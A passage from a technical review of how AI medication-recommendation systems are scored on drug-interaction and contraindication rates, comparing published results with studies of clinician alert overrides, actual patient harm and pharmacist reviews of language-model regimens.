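But the zeros don't show that the regimens are free of contraindicated drugs. If the example patient's angioedema appears only in the free-text notes, lisinopril passes both the filter and the scoring. Errors in the table could also make the filter remove a drug the patient needs, such as misoprostol for a woman who needs it after giving birth, and the score would improve.

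The published rates of 0.0000 may include a few flags. If patients had about 15 diagnoses each, roughly three flags in the whole test set would still round to 0.0000. RareAgents, the earlier multi-agent system, also scored 0.0000 on MIMIC-III with Claude, although it lacked SafeRx-Agent's filter and proposed 9.56 drugs per patient. Contraindication flags are so rare in this dataset that a system can score close to zero without looking up contraindications.

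The evaluations of SafeDrug and FLAME are partly circular too, because the list that shapes their training is also used to calculate their interaction rates. Their task is harder than SafeRx-Agent's because they have to avoid listed pairs in new patients without checking the finished regimen against the list. A low rate shows that they learned the list well enough to do this, but not that the list contains the right pairs.

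### Scoring with rules from another source

One remedy is to score a system with rules its developers didn't use to build it. Jiang and colleagues tried this with SEMPA, whose proposing model and critic exchange drafts and objections for up to five rounds.

SEMPA uses interaction data in several places. The models receive notes from DrugBank about the candidate drugs, and a final program removes drugs when a regimen exceeds the severity limit. Before testing, SEMPA also rewrites its own instructions using past cases, and the score that separates good cases from bad ones rewards low interaction severity.

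Jiang and colleagues tested SEMPA on 100 hospital visits from MIMIC-IV. The table includes RETAIN, a neural network from 2016 that doesn't use interaction data, and ReAct, a method in which a language model alternates between reasoning and using tools.

| System | Interaction rate | Jaccard similarity | Average number of drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RETAIN | 0.087 | 0.294 | 24.4 |
| SafeDrug | 0.076 | 0.307 | 24.4 |
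| SEMPA | 0.017 | 0.312 | 19.5 |
| ReAct | 0.0005 | 0.094 | Not stated |
| SEMPA without the critic | 0.000 | 0.187 | Not stated |

SEMPA has a 77.5% lower interaction rate than SafeDrug and agrees slightly more with clinicians. The two systems with the lowest rates agree with clinicians far less. Jiang and colleagues explain that without the critic, SEMPA proposes a small, cautious regimen that leaves some of the patient's diagnoses untreated.

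Without the final program, the interaction rate was still only 0.018. The DrugBank notes seem to matter more than the program. In one case, the critic flagged metformin and ketorolac for a patient with poor kidney function, and later warfarin. When Jiang and colleagues removed the notes, the critic no longer flagged these drugs.

Comparing SEMPA's reported F1 of 0.73 with SafeDrug's 0.46 is not fair. Jiang and colleagues calculate F1 from drug classes but Jaccard similarity from exact names. Even a method with a Jaccard similarity of 0.01 got an F1 of 0.52, higher than SafeDrug's.

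Because SEMPA's final program uses interaction rules, Jiang and colleagues also checked its regimens against the Beers and STOPP/START criteria for older adults. They report the results relative to RETAIN:

- 61% less prescribing flagged by Beers
- 58% fewer STOPP flags
- 34% better coverage of the useful drugs that START recommends

The START result is the most informative, because a system can't improve it by prescribing less. Together, the three results suggest that SEMPA makes better choices than RETAIN and doesn't simply avoid flags.

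But RETAIN is a weak baseline. It had the highest interaction rate of the systems in the main comparison, and it proposed 25% more drugs than SEMPA, which gave it more chances to break a rule. If flags grow in proportion to the number of drugs, SEMPA would have about 20% fewer flags just because it proposed fewer drugs. A comparison with SafeDrug would have been more useful, since SafeDrug was also designed to reduce interactions.

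Jiang and colleagues give only percentages, so a fall from 18 flags to 7 would look the same as a fall from 180 to 70. The counts matter because the sample has only 100 visits, and the Beers result covers only patients aged 65 and over. In the main text, they refer readers to an appendix for a breakdown by rule, but the appendix just repeats the same three percentages.

Drug codes may also have favoured SEMPA, which names individual drugs, while RETAIN proposes ATC level 3 groups. One group, A10B, contains both metformin and the sulfonylureas, and the Beers criteria advise against sulfonylureas as a first choice for diabetes. Depending on how the team converted groups into drugs, RETAIN could be flagged for a sulfonylurea where a doctor would have prescribed metformin. The paper doesn't explain the conversion.

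### How independent are the other rules?

Beers and STOPP/START are separate from DrugBank but overlap with it in content. For example, Beers and most interaction databases include a warning against combining warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, so a system that avoids this pair because of DrugBank will also do better on Beers. The audit therefore partly repeats the original test. The overlap doesn't invalidate the audit, since agreement between sources makes a warning more credible.

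SEMPA's language model probably also learned about the criteria in training, because they are widely published. Jiang and colleagues' error analysis supports this. In six of the 23 visits with the lowest accuracy, the two models couldn't resolve a conflict between clinical guidelines, such as the one between Beers and intensive care guidance on benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, for patients with delirium. Knowing the rules is a strength in an AI system, as it is in a doctor, but it means the audit measures how well SEMPA follows familiar guidance, not whether it avoids problems that its developers never considered.

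The same analysis found a problem that wouldn't show up in the interaction rate or the Beers result. In eight of the 23 visits, the critic flagged kidney or liver damage, and the proposing model dropped the entire drug class when it could have lowered the dose. The critic didn't flag the omission, because dropping the drugs gave the regimen the best possible safety score.

Developers could make the test more independent by hiding part of the interaction list from the system. For SafeRx-Agent, they could remove a random fifth of the interacting pairs from the filter's table and score the regimens only on those hidden pairs. They would still have to account for regimen size, because cutting a regimen from ten drugs to eight removes 38% of its pairs. The number of hidden pairs flagged would therefore fall by about that much even if the filter removed drugs at random. A larger fall would suggest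 that the language model can detect dangerous combinations missing from the table.

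## Should an AI regimen contain fewer flagged interactions than doctors' own prescriptions?

Doctors' prescriptions contain many flagged interactions. In SafeDrug's MIMIC-III data, the recorded prescriptions have a pairwise interaction rate of 0.081, which would mean about 15 flagged pairs in a regimen of 20 drugs. Researchers disagree about whether an AI system should aim for a lower rate. Some see the flagged interactions as mistakes to correct, while others see most of them as ordinary treatment that a system would be wrong to avoid.

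### The case for beating the doctors' rate

Yang and colleagues argue that a system should have a lower interaction rate than human experts because it learns from an interaction database as well as from past prescriptions. They note that doctors may prescribe interacting drugs by mistake.

This is plausible for many individual errors. The doctor who treats the example patient's urinary infection may not notice that a cardiologist has prescribed warfarin, whereas a program can check every pair of drugs in the regimen.

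However, doctors often have the same information, because many hospitals use ordering software that shows an alert when a doctor orders an interacting drug. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) reviewed eight controlled studies of such software and found that the alerts changed prescribing only modestly. Doctors' ignorance of the interaction therefore can't explain every flagged pair.

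The rate of 0.081 also makes doctors look worse than they are. If a doctor notices an interaction and replaces one of the drugs, the merged record of the stay still contains both, so the pair still counts as a flagged interaction.

Yang and colleagues found that SafeDrug agreed less with doctors on visits where the doctors' recorded prescriptions had a high interaction rate. They suggest that it proposes fewer drugs for these patients to keep the rate down. The prescriptions alone don't show whether doctors prescribed some of the missing drugs by mistake or whether these patients had several serious illnesses and needed the whole combination.

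### The case against

Many flagged pairs are standard treatment. For example, doctors often give patients with heart failure both an ACE inhibitor and spironolactone. Both drugs can raise potassium, so the interaction is real, but each helps these patients live longer. Doctors manage the risk with blood tests.

Two papers on neural networks for medication recommendation criticise the interaction rate because of this kind of conflict. In *Context-Aware Safe Medication Recommendations with Molecular Graph and DDI Graph Embedding*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) present a system called Carmen and argue that SafeDrug's conservative recommendations make it less accurate, because the interaction data sometimes disagree with doctors' prescriptions.

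Chok, Kim and colleagues (2025) conclude in *HiRef* that the interaction rate may not be a meaningful measure of safety, because TWOSIDES flags are based on statistical associations and many of the flagged combinations appear in MIMIC prescriptions. They moved the rate from their main results to an appendix.

Chok and colleagues also warn that strictly avoiding flagged pairs may reduce a system's performance, by which they mean its agreement with the recorded prescriptions. Agreement falls whenever the system leaves out a drug that doctors ordered, even if the order was a mistake, so lower agreement doesn't show that patients would get worse treatment.

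The loss can also be very small. Chen, Li and colleagues trained two older systems, SafeDrug and GAMENet, with and without a penalty for interactions. On MIMIC-III, SafeDrug's Jaccard similarity was almost the same with the penalty (0.5035) as without it (0.5042), and GAMENet's rose from 0.509 to 0.516 with the penalty. SafeDrug's developers found a large loss only when they set very low targets for the interaction rate.

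Whether HiRef does better than SafeDrug depends on the measure. On MIMIC-III, HiRef agrees more with doctors' prescriptions (a Jaccard similarity of 0.483, compared with 0.464) but has a higher interaction rate (0.078, compared with 0.062). HiRef is also higher on both measures on MIMIC-IV.

### Counting only pairs that doctors never ordered

Chen, Li and colleagues proposed counting only "adverse DDIs", which they define as flagged pairs that don't appear in any recorded prescription in the test set. Chok and colleagues report this as a rate called aDDI. It takes three steps:

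1. List every drug pair in the test set's recorded prescriptions.
2. Delete those pairs from the interaction list.
3. Calculate the interaction rate with the remaining list.

Chok and colleagues don't give a formula for aDDI, so the last column below assumes that it has the same denominator as the ordinary rate. The results are for MIMIC-III. Logistic regression is a simple statistical model.

| System | Interaction rate | aDDI | Share of flagged pairs that doctors also ordered |
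|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.0750 | 0.00032 | 99.6% |
| SafeDrug | 0.0624 | 0.00012 | 99.8% |
| HiRef | 0.0782 | 0.00020 | 99.7% |
| Carmen | 0.0875 | 0.00026 | 99.7% |

The systems hardly ever propose a flagged pair that doctors in the test set never used, which is the kind of pair aDDI counts. If logistic regression proposed as many drugs per visit as the doctors did (24.2), each visit would have about 21 flagged pairs, but only one visit in 11 would have a pair that counts towards aDDI.

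But this test is very easy to pass, because one doctor's order is enough to remove a pair from the list. If Chok and colleagues followed SafeDrug in testing on a sixth of the data, their MIMIC-III test set has about 2,350 visits. At 24.2 drugs per visit, these contain roughly 660,000 drug pairs. The 131 drug codes can form only 8,515 different pairs, so the average pair appears about 78 times. Almost any two common drug groups will appear together at least once.

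All three of the example patient's flagged pairs would almost certainly drop out of the count. The proposal would then have an aDDI of zero, even though trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole could make the patient bleed.

The result also depends on the size of the test set, because more pairs are removed when there are more prescriptions. MIMIC-IV has about eight times as many visits as MIMIC-III in this study. For 10 of the 11 systems that Chok and colleagues compared, the ordinary interaction rate was higher on MIMIC-IV but aDDI was lower. Logistic regression's ordinary rate rose from 0.075 to 0.088, while its aDDI fell from 0.00032 to 0.00010.

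Small aDDI values are also hard to reproduce. Chen, Li and colleagues report that Carmen proposed no adverse pairs in 20 test runs. When Chok and colleagues ran Carmen on MIMIC-III, its aDDI was 0.00026, which would mean about 170 adverse pairs across a test set of 2,350 visits. Carmen also had the highest ordinary interaction rate of the 11 systems. The two teams prepared the data differently and may have counted differently, but someone who read only the first paper would think Carmen had eliminated adverse pairs.

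### Does common use show that a pair is safe?

Ordinary prescribing includes many interactions that references rate as serious. In *City-wide Electronic Health Records Reveal Gender and Age Biases*, Correia, Kohler and colleagues (2018) studied 18 months of records from the public health system in Blumenau, a Brazilian city of about 340,000 people. Of about a million pairs of drugs that patients received for overlapping periods outside hospital, 26,524, or almost 3%, were known interactions. They took the interactions from DrugBank and the severity ratings from Drugs.com.

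| Severity | Flagged pairs | Share of flagged pairs | Patients affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 5,968 | 22.5% | 5,224 |
| Moderate | 18,335 | 69.1% | 12,711 |
| Minor | 542 | 2.0% | 528 |
| Not rated | 1,679 | 6.3% | 1,493 |

The 3% rate isn't comparable with the 8.1% in MIMIC-III, because the patients, interaction lists and drug codes all differ. Comparing a system's rate with doctors' also reveals little by itself, because with this severity mix, the system could cut the doctors' interaction rate by more than three-quarters and still propose every major interaction that the doctors prescribed.

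Some of the major interactions were common. For instance, 2,117 patients received both aspirin and ibuprofen, with supplies that overlapped for 53 days on average. Ibuprofen can block aspirin's protection against heart attacks. Occasional ibuprofen shouldn't matter much, though, and some patients may have taken it only when they needed it, so we can't tell from the number of patients how many lost the protection. Another 892 received simvastatin with the antifungal fluconazole, a combination that can damage muscle.

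Far fewer patients, only ten, received simvastatin with the antibiotic erythromycin. The FDA had warned against this combination in 2011 because of the risk of muscle damage. Doctors mostly avoided this dangerous pair, as the reasoning behind aDDI would predict. Yet those ten patients would have been enough to remove the pair from the aDDI count.

If doctors rarely prescribe two drugs together, that doesn't prove the pair is dangerous either, because each drug may be rare on its own. If doctors give each drug to one patient in 200, and the choices are independent, only one patient in 40,000 gets both. A test set of 2,350 visits would probably contain no such patient, even if the pair were harmless.

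A better sign that doctors avoid a pair of drugs is that it appears much less often than chance would predict. If 20% of patients receive one drug and 20% receive another, about 94 of 2,350 visits would include both by chance. If only five do, doctors may be avoiding the combination. Researchers would still have to check that the drugs aren't for different kinds of patients, such as children and older adults.

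Correia and colleagues made a similar comparison for the whole population. They simulated patients who received random drugs but had as many overlapping drug pairs as real patients of the same age. Children and young adults had fewer interactions than the simulation predicted, but people over 50 had more. Correia and colleagues call this "shocking", since doctors ought to do better than chance. This may be partly because older patients often take several drugs for related illnesses, and drugs that act on the same organ are more likely to interact than drugs chosen at random.

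The study also found a gap between women and men that is harder to explain by medical need. Women were only 7% more likely than men to receive overlapping drugs, but 59% more likely to receive an interacting pair and 87% more likely to receive a pair with a major interaction. Excluding contraceptives lowered the 59% figure only to 55%. An AI system that matched the doctors' average rate could reproduce this gap, which the average would not show.

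### Why doctors accept flagged pairs

When hospital software shows an interaction alert, the doctor can usually override it and order the drug anyway. Clinicians override an estimated 79.8% of interaction alerts, according to a review of 44 studies (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025, *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*).

Many doctors plan to manage the risk of an interaction instead of avoiding the drugs. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a hospital in Saudi Arabia overrode 92.2% of 7,098 alerts. Their most common reasons were that they would monitor the patient (33%) or adjust the dose (27.1%). An AI regimen without doses or a monitoring plan can't show either precaution, so the same flagged pair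 may be acceptable in a doctor's prescription but riskier in the AI's.

Other alerts are false alarms. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* describes 38,409 alerts for "very severe" interactions at a large teaching hospital, where prescribers overrode 88.2% of them. Pharmacists recommended a change in only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed.

Nearly half of that hospital's alerts concerned one combination, a newer blood-thinning tablet with an injected form of heparin. The software checked for overlapping orders over too long a period, so it probably flagged many patients who were just switching from one drug to the other. MIMIC's merged drug lists can create the same kind of false flag.

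Sometimes the alert is right, but the solution is to replace one drug with a similar one. In *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts*, another Saudi study, the most common overridden interaction in the "avoid" category was clopidogrel with a proton pump inhibitor. Clopidogrel prevents clots but can cause stomach bleeding, and proton pump inhibitors protect the stomach. One of them, omeprazole, makes clopidogrel less effective, while pantoprazole has much less effect on it. A system could choose pantoprazole to protect the stomach and avoid most of the interaction, but the two proton pump inhibitors share a code even at ATC level 4, so the interaction rate wouldn't change.

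Doctors don't always consider an alert before overriding it. A doctor who has dismissed 20 pointless warnings may dismiss the next one without reading it. Ray and Wilson (2026) define alert fatigue as dismissing alerts because they are too numerous or irrelevant, and note that researchers lack clear criteria for identifying it.

O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share of overrides reviewers judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90% across studies. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, an earlier review, reports excellent agreement between reviewers within studies, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the range. The studies differ in which alerts the software shows and what reviewers accept as a good reason for an override.

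*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examines a health system that had already removed many of the unimportant alerts. Primary care clinicians linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals accepted 40% of the 24,849 alerts that remained. Reviewers examined 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often, and judged 68.2% of them appropriate. The rest put patients at risk of problems such as very low blood pressure or serotonin syndrome, a dangerous reaction to too much serotonin.

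### A short list of pairs that should almost never occur

Doctors' behaviour is an especially poor guide for the most dangerous interactions. Edrees, Amato and Wong (2020), in *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides*, studied a year of alerts at a US academic health centre. One group of alerts covered interactions so severe that the hospital had previously used "hard stops" to prevent doctors from placing the order, but the new software let doctors override these alerts.

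| | Highest-severity interactions | Other high-priority interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 221 | 15,790 |
| Overridden | 87.3% | 95.8% |
| Overrides reviewed | 193 | 371 |
| Judged appropriate | 0.5% | 68.7% |

Reviewers judged only one of the 193 highest-severity overrides appropriate. If these orders were in a test set, aDDI would count every pair as acceptable.

The study's overall figure, that 45.4% of overrides were appropriate, understates the rate at the centre because the highest-severity group makes up a third of the reviewed sample but only about 1% of all overrides. Weighting the two groups by their real numbers gives roughly 68%. Doctors were therefore usually right to override, except in the highest-severity group, where they were almost always wrong.

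A short list can target that group. In 2012, a US expert panel considered 31 high-risk interactions and agreed on 15 that all electronic record systems should warn about. The panel took into account how severe each interaction was, whether doctors had an alternative drug, and whether monitoring could control the risk. Under these criteria, an ACE inhibitor with spironolactone would be a poor candidate for the list despite the potassium risk, because blood tests can catch the problem.

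For an AI system, the target on such a list should be zero, and researchers should report each violation individually. The test also needs to be large, because a system with no violations in n patients could still have a true rate as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. With the 901 patients in SafeRx-Agent's MIMIC-III test set, finding no violations would rule out only rates above about one patient in 300.

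The list also needs individual drug names. With ATC level 4 codes, a rule against simvastatin with erythromycin would also flag pravastatin with azithromycin, a much safer combination.

### Choosing a baseline

The right baseline depends on what the researchers want to know.

| Baseline | What it can test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero flags on a long list | Whether the software obeys its own list | Rewards leaving out drugs that patients need |
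| The doctors' rate | Whether the regimens resemble ordinary practice | Includes doctors' mistakes and false flags |
| Zero flags on a short list | Whether the system avoids the worst combinations | Misses every danger that isn't on the list |

Regimens with equal interaction rates can contain very different interactions, even when the regimens are the same length and researchers calculate the doctors' and the system's rates the same way. Suppose a doctor's prescription has six flagged pairs. One system proposes the same six, and another avoids them but introduces six new ones. Both systems match the doctor's rate, but only the second has added interactions that nobody chose to accept for this patient.

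Researchers could separate these cases by sorting each patient's flagged pairs into those that appear in both regimens, only in the doctor's or only in the AI's. This is stricter than aDDI, which doesn't count a pair if any patient in the test set received it. None of the example patient's three flagged pairs appears in the doctor's prescription when drugs are matched by name, so all three would count against the AI.

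Pharmacists could then review a sample from each group without knowing which regimens came from doctors. If most of the interactions flagged only in the doctors' regimens were prescribing mistakes, Yang and colleagues would be right to expect a lower rate from AI. If most were part of necessary treatment, the lower rate would suggest that the system was leaving out drugs patients needed.

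## Do lower rates mean fewer harmed patients?

A lower interaction or contraindication rate means fewer harmed patients only if the flagged problems that were avoided would have caused injury, and most wouldn't have. When researchers followed up flagged interactions in Australian hospitals, about one in 200 had harmed the patient. No published study seems to have tested whether AI regimens with lower rates are safer, so the evidence has to come from studies of doctors' prescriptions and from clinicians' reviews of AI advice.

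### From a flag to an injury

The example patient's flag for warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole stands for a possible bleed. Several things have to happen before the patient bleeds:

1. The interaction is real and not just an entry in a list.
2. The patient takes both drugs over the same days.
3. The doses are high enough, and the overlap long enough, for warfarin's effect to build up.
4. The patient is susceptible, for instance because of old age or another drug that causes bleeding.
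5. Nobody tests the patient's clotting and lowers the warfarin dose in time.
6. The stronger effect of warfarin causes a bleed.

An interaction check shows only that two drugs appear together on a list of interactions. If each of the six steps leading from a flag to an injury had a 50% chance of happening once the previous one had, one flag in 64 would end in an injury.

The chance of injury also differs greatly between flagged pairs. Suppose a system's regimens contain 100 flagged pairs, 95 with a 1 in 1,000 risk of injury each and five with a 1 in 20 risk each. Removing 50 of the low-risk pairs halves the count but prevents only 14% of the expected injuries, while removing the five high-risk pairs lowers the count by 5% and prevents 72%.

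### How many flagged interactions cause harm?

Listed interactions are common in hospitals. *Drug-drug interactions and their harmful effects in hospitalised patients* (Zheng, Richardson and colleagues, 2018) combined earlier studies and estimated that 33% of general patients and 67% of intensive care patients had at least one. The review could not estimate how many patients were harmed, because very few of its 27 papers examined harm.

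Santos, Macieira and colleagues (2020), in *Prevalence of clinically manifested drug interactions in hospitalized patients*, searched for studies that checked whether drug interactions had affected hospitalized patients. They pooled ten, with about 6,500 patients, and estimated that 9.2% had an interaction that showed up in their symptoms or test results (95% confidence interval 4.0% to 19.7%). The individual studies' figures ranged from 1.2% to 64%.

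The 64% comes from the only study in an intensive care unit, which supplied over a third of all the affected patients in the review. The figure looks doubtful because 64% of the study's 400 patients would be 256 people, each with at least one manifested interaction, but the review lists only 208 such interactions for that study. The doubt is unfortunate for AI research, since MIMIC-III consists entirely of intensive care patients.

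The ten studies also counted different things. One counted an interaction as relevant if it led doctors to change a dose or stop a drug, so its count could include problems that were caught before anyone was hurt.

*The impact of drug-drug interaction alerts on drug-drug interactions and patient harms* (Baysari, Li and colleagues) reports on a larger Australian project that used a single method across five hospitals. Pharmacists reviewed over 2,000 patient charts and found 37,229 potential interactions, of which only 200 (0.5%) harmed the patient. About 75% of patients had a potential interaction, and 48% had one that was clinically relevant, meaning that it could have harmed that particular patient.

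Three of the five hospitals had no interaction alerts. The figures from those three show where the flags drop out.

| Stage | Interactions | Share of all listed |
|---|---|---|
| Listed as moderate or severe | 15,860 | 100% |
| Clinically relevant to the patient | 4,285 | 27% |
| Relevant, and the patient received both drugs close enough together | 2,904 | 18% |
| Probably or certainly harmed the patient | 76 | 0.5% |

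The 76 harmful interactions occurred in 11 of 1,170 patients, about seven per harmed patient, so even a count of harmful interactions is a poor measure of how many people were hurt. Including cases where the interaction was only a possible cause of harm raises the number of patients from 11 to 27.

Dose was a factor in 30% of the interactions that the pharmacists dismissed, and route in 10%. Most of the AI regimens in earlier sections include neither dose nor route, so a reviewer couldn't dismiss their flags on the same grounds.

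These harm figures may be too low, because the reviewers relied on hospital records and could not see injuries that occurred after discharge. The figures also reflect the care that patients received. If an AI regimen has no monitoring plan, more of its flagged interactions and contraindications could lead to injuries.

### Fewer flags but not fewer dangerous ones

The Australian project also provides direct evidence that the number of flags can fall without patients becoming safer. In *Electronic medical record-integrated opioid-related drug-drug interaction alerts and associated harm*, Young, Baysari and colleagues (2026) studied 1,144 patients in the same five hospitals who received an opioid painkiller and at least one other drug. Two of the hospitals had introduced software that interrupted doctors with an alert when an opioid interacted with another drug.

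The alerts reduced potential interactions (odds ratio 0.55). As a rough guide, that would lower the share of patients with at least one from 74% to 61%. But the odds of a clinically relevant interaction hardly changed (odds ratio 1.06, confidence interval 0.72 to 1.55). Doctors seem to have dropped mainly combinations that posed little risk. An AI filter using a similar list could easily do the same.

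Young and colleagues found no reduction in harm either, but their evidence is much weaker. Only 11 patients in the whole study were harmed, so the study could have missed even a large benefit.

Limiting alerts to high-risk drug combinations may work better than using a longer list. In a randomised trial of this approach in nine intensive care units, patients received 12% fewer high-risk combinations. The trial is described in *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs*, a news item from AONL, a US organisation for nurse leaders. A drop in high-risk combinations is more relevant to patient harm than a drop in all flags, but it still doesn't measure injuries.

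### Do contraindicated drugs lead to worse outcomes?

There is even less evidence for contraindications. In *Association of Drug–Disease Interactions with Mortality or Readmission*, Inglis, Caughey and colleagues reviewed research on drugs that can worsen a patient's other conditions. They screened 563 studies of hospital patients and found four that measured deaths or readmissions.

Three of the four studies, with 5,705 patients in total, could be combined, and they showed no link with readmission (odds ratio 1.0, confidence interval 0.80 to 1.38). This doesn't show that contraindicated drugs are harmless, because the interval includes a 38% increase in the odds and the studies defined the problem in different ways.

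Two of the studies did find worse outcomes. In one, heart failure patients who took diltiazem, a drug that can weaken the heartbeat, returned to hospital more often. In the other, patients whose drugs were unsuitable for their kidney function were more likely to die. This suggests specific contraindications can predict harm even if a broad count doesn't.

### Harms that neither rate counts

Interactions cause a minority of reported drug injuries. *Adverse drug reactions caused by drug-drug interactions* covers 1,209 reports to the Croatian medicines agency from 2005 to 2008 that involved more than one drug. Of these, 468 contained a potential interaction, but an interaction had caused the reaction in only 94 (7.8% of the 1,209). The true share may be higher, because people can only report an interaction if they recognise it.

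The table gives examples of harm a regimen could cause while scoring zero on both rates, or no worse than a much safer regimen.

| Problem | Example | Why the rates miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | Methotrexate for arthritis every day instead of once a week, which can kill | The drug code is the same at any dose |
| Wrong route | Vincristine, a cancer drug, injected into the spine instead of a vein, which is usually fatal | The drug code is the same for both routes |
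| Needed drug left out | No anticoagulant for the example patient's atrial fibrillation | A missing drug can't produce a flag |
| Duplicate therapy | Lisinopril and ramipril, two ACE inhibitors | They share a code at ATC level 4, so the regimen lists it once |
| No indication | A stomach-acid drug that the patient no longer needs | It may not conflict with any other drug or diagnosis |
| Three or more drugs acting together | An ACE inhibitor, a diuretic and ibuprofen, which together can cause sudden kidney failure | The check scores each pair separately |

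The last problem is common. In the three Australian hospitals without alerts, 55% of the clinically relevant interactions were in patients taking at least one more drug with the same effect. A pairwise check may flag all three pairs in the kidney example, but it scores them the same as three unrelated interactions, even though the risk is concentrated in one organ.

### What pharmacists found in AI regimens

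Clinicians who read a whole regimen can catch these problems. In *Large language models management of complex medication regimens* (2025), seven intensive care pharmacists reviewed regimens that four models had written for seven invented patients, without knowing which model had written each one. The team ran the models in autumn 2023, so all four are now several generations old.

| Model | Drugs proposed for the seven patients | Errors per regimen | Reviews reporting a life-threatening recommendation | Regimens with at least one such review |
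|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 106 | 4.1 | 8 of 49 (16.3%) | 3 of 7 |
| Llama-2-70b | 111 | 6.9 | 14 of 49 (28.6%) | 6 of 7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 89 | 4.6 | 19 of 49 (38.8%) | 7 of 7 |
| Claude-2 | 78 | 4.9 | 28 of 49 (57.1%) | 7 of 7 |

Depending on the model, pharmacists found a life-threatening recommendation in 16.3% to 57.1% of their reviews, though the abstract describes these figures as shares of regimens. Each model wrote seven regimens and seven pharmacists reviewed each one, making 49 reviews per model. If one pharmacist's finding is enough to count a regimen as dangerous, the range becomes 43% to 100% of regimens. The ranges differ because the pharmacists often disagreed. For example, at least one pharmacist found a life-threatening recommendation in each of GPT-3.5's seven regimens, but on average fewer than three of the seven pharmacists did.

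The number of errors per regimen is also less alarming than it sounds, because most were opportunities for improvement, such as replacing a twice-daily drug with a once-daily one. Between 26% and 32% of the errors were drugs that the patient had no reason to take, which interaction and contraindication rates are not designed to count.

The number of errors was a poor measure of danger. Llama-2 made the most errors, but pharmacists reported twice as many life-threatening recommendations from Claude-2. Claude-2 also proposed the fewest drugs, so an interaction check would have had the fewest pairs to flag. The study has no interaction rates, so we can't tell whether they would have ranked the models correctly.

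### Finding a problem and solving it in the NHS

In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) gave an AI system the coded records of real patients in north-west England and asked it to identify problems with each patient's current drugs and recommend what to do. The system ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, and had no access to drug references. An experienced clinician judged its answers for 277 patients.

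| Result | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| System flagged a patient who had a problem | 206 of 206 | 100% |
| System also identified the problems correctly and completely | 121 of 206 | 58.7% |
| System also recommended the right action | 71 of 206 | 34.5% |
| System left a patient without a problem alone | 59 of 71 | 83.1% |

The paper's main result is that the system was fully correct for 46.9% of patients (130 of 277). These 130 include 71 patients whose problems it solved and 59 who had no problem. Among patients who needed a change, it got everything right for only about a third. The text of the paper gives this share as 58.7%, but that is 71 of the 121 patients who had reached the final stage.

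The 100% detection rate is probably an overestimate. The clinician saw the system's answer before judging the patient, which makes it harder to notice a problem the system missed. Also, when Normand and colleagues ran the system again, it flagged only 96.4% of the patients it had flagged the first time, which suggests another run would have missed about seven of the 206.

Factual mistakes caused only 25 of the 178 failures. More often, the system had the rule right but misapplied it to the patient. It proposed restarting four heart drugs for a frail 80-year-old woman who had stopped them nine months earlier. It also treated two strengths of ramipril as an accidental duplicate, although the patient needed both tablets to reach a dose of 3.75 mg.

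### When removing a flag is the dangerous choice

Normand and colleagues also had a clinician grade the harm that would result if someone followed the system's faulty advice without checking it. About 48% of the cases would cause no harm, 44% mild harm and 7.5% moderate harm. The one case that could cause severe harm came from acting on a correct contraindication.

The patient, a 76-year-old woman with heart failure and atrial fibrillation, was taking verapamil. Verapamil can make heart failure worse, so the system recommended stopping it at once. But the drug was probably also controlling her heart rate, and stopping it without a replacement could let her heart race. If verapamil was her only flagged contraindication, the system's advice would have lowered her contraindication rate to zero.

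Another patient was taking methotrexate with naproxen, an anti-inflammatory painkiller. The system recognised the interaction and recommended withholding the methotrexate, but doing so could have brought back a serious disease. The clinician wanted the system to consult the specialist first. The system's advice would score well on an interaction rate.

### How often did the clinician agree with a flag?

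In the NHS evaluation, Normand and colleagues also searched the records for patients with likely problems, using rules that experts had developed for general practice. The clinician agreed that the flagged problem needed action in 51 of 73 cases (70%).

| Rule | Clinician agreed |
|---|---|
| Anti-inflammatory painkiller with a peptic ulcer | 9 of 9 |
| Diltiazem or verapamil with heart failure | 6 of 6 |
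| Methotrexate without folic acid | 7 of 9 |
| Warfarin with an antibiotic | 7 of 10 |
| Combined hormonal contraceptive with severe obesity | 6 of 9 |
| Beta-blocker with asthma | 6 of 10 |
| Antipsychotic with dementia | 5 of 9 |
| Methotrexate without liver tests | 5 of 10 |

The numbers for each rule are small, but the overall rate of 70% is far above the 27% of listed interactions that pharmacists considered relevant in the Australian hospitals. The patients and methods differ, so the gap only suggests that a few carefully chosen rules match clinical judgement better than a long list does.

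In 20 of the 22 cases where the clinician rejected the flag, the patient had a different problem that did need action. Flags therefore tend to pick out complicated patients as well as dangerous drugs. A study that only checked whether patients with more flags came to more harm could be misleading, because complicated patients would be at greater risk anyway.

The system also did better on problems that the rules cover. It recommended the right action for 40 of the 52 patients with a confirmed rule violation, or 77%, compared with 34.5% of all patients with a problem. The 77% comes from an easier task, since the system had to handle only one issue correctly, but a benchmark built from these rules alone would still have more than doubled the system's score.

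### Dosing errors and newer models

Dose was a weak point in another test of prescribing advice. In *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (2025), Ong, Jin and colleagues planted 91 errors in 40 invented cases from 16 medical and surgical specialties. An expert panel judged that 29 of the errors could cause serious harm. Six pharmacists in Singapore looked for the errors, sometimes with help from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model.

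The pharmacists found 46% of the planted errors on their own and 61% with the model's help, while the model alone found 51%. These differences were not statistically significant. Of the errors that could cause serious harm, the model found 52% alone and 66% with a pharmacist. But only about a third of the problems the model reported matched a planted error, so a pharmacist would have many false alarms to sort through.

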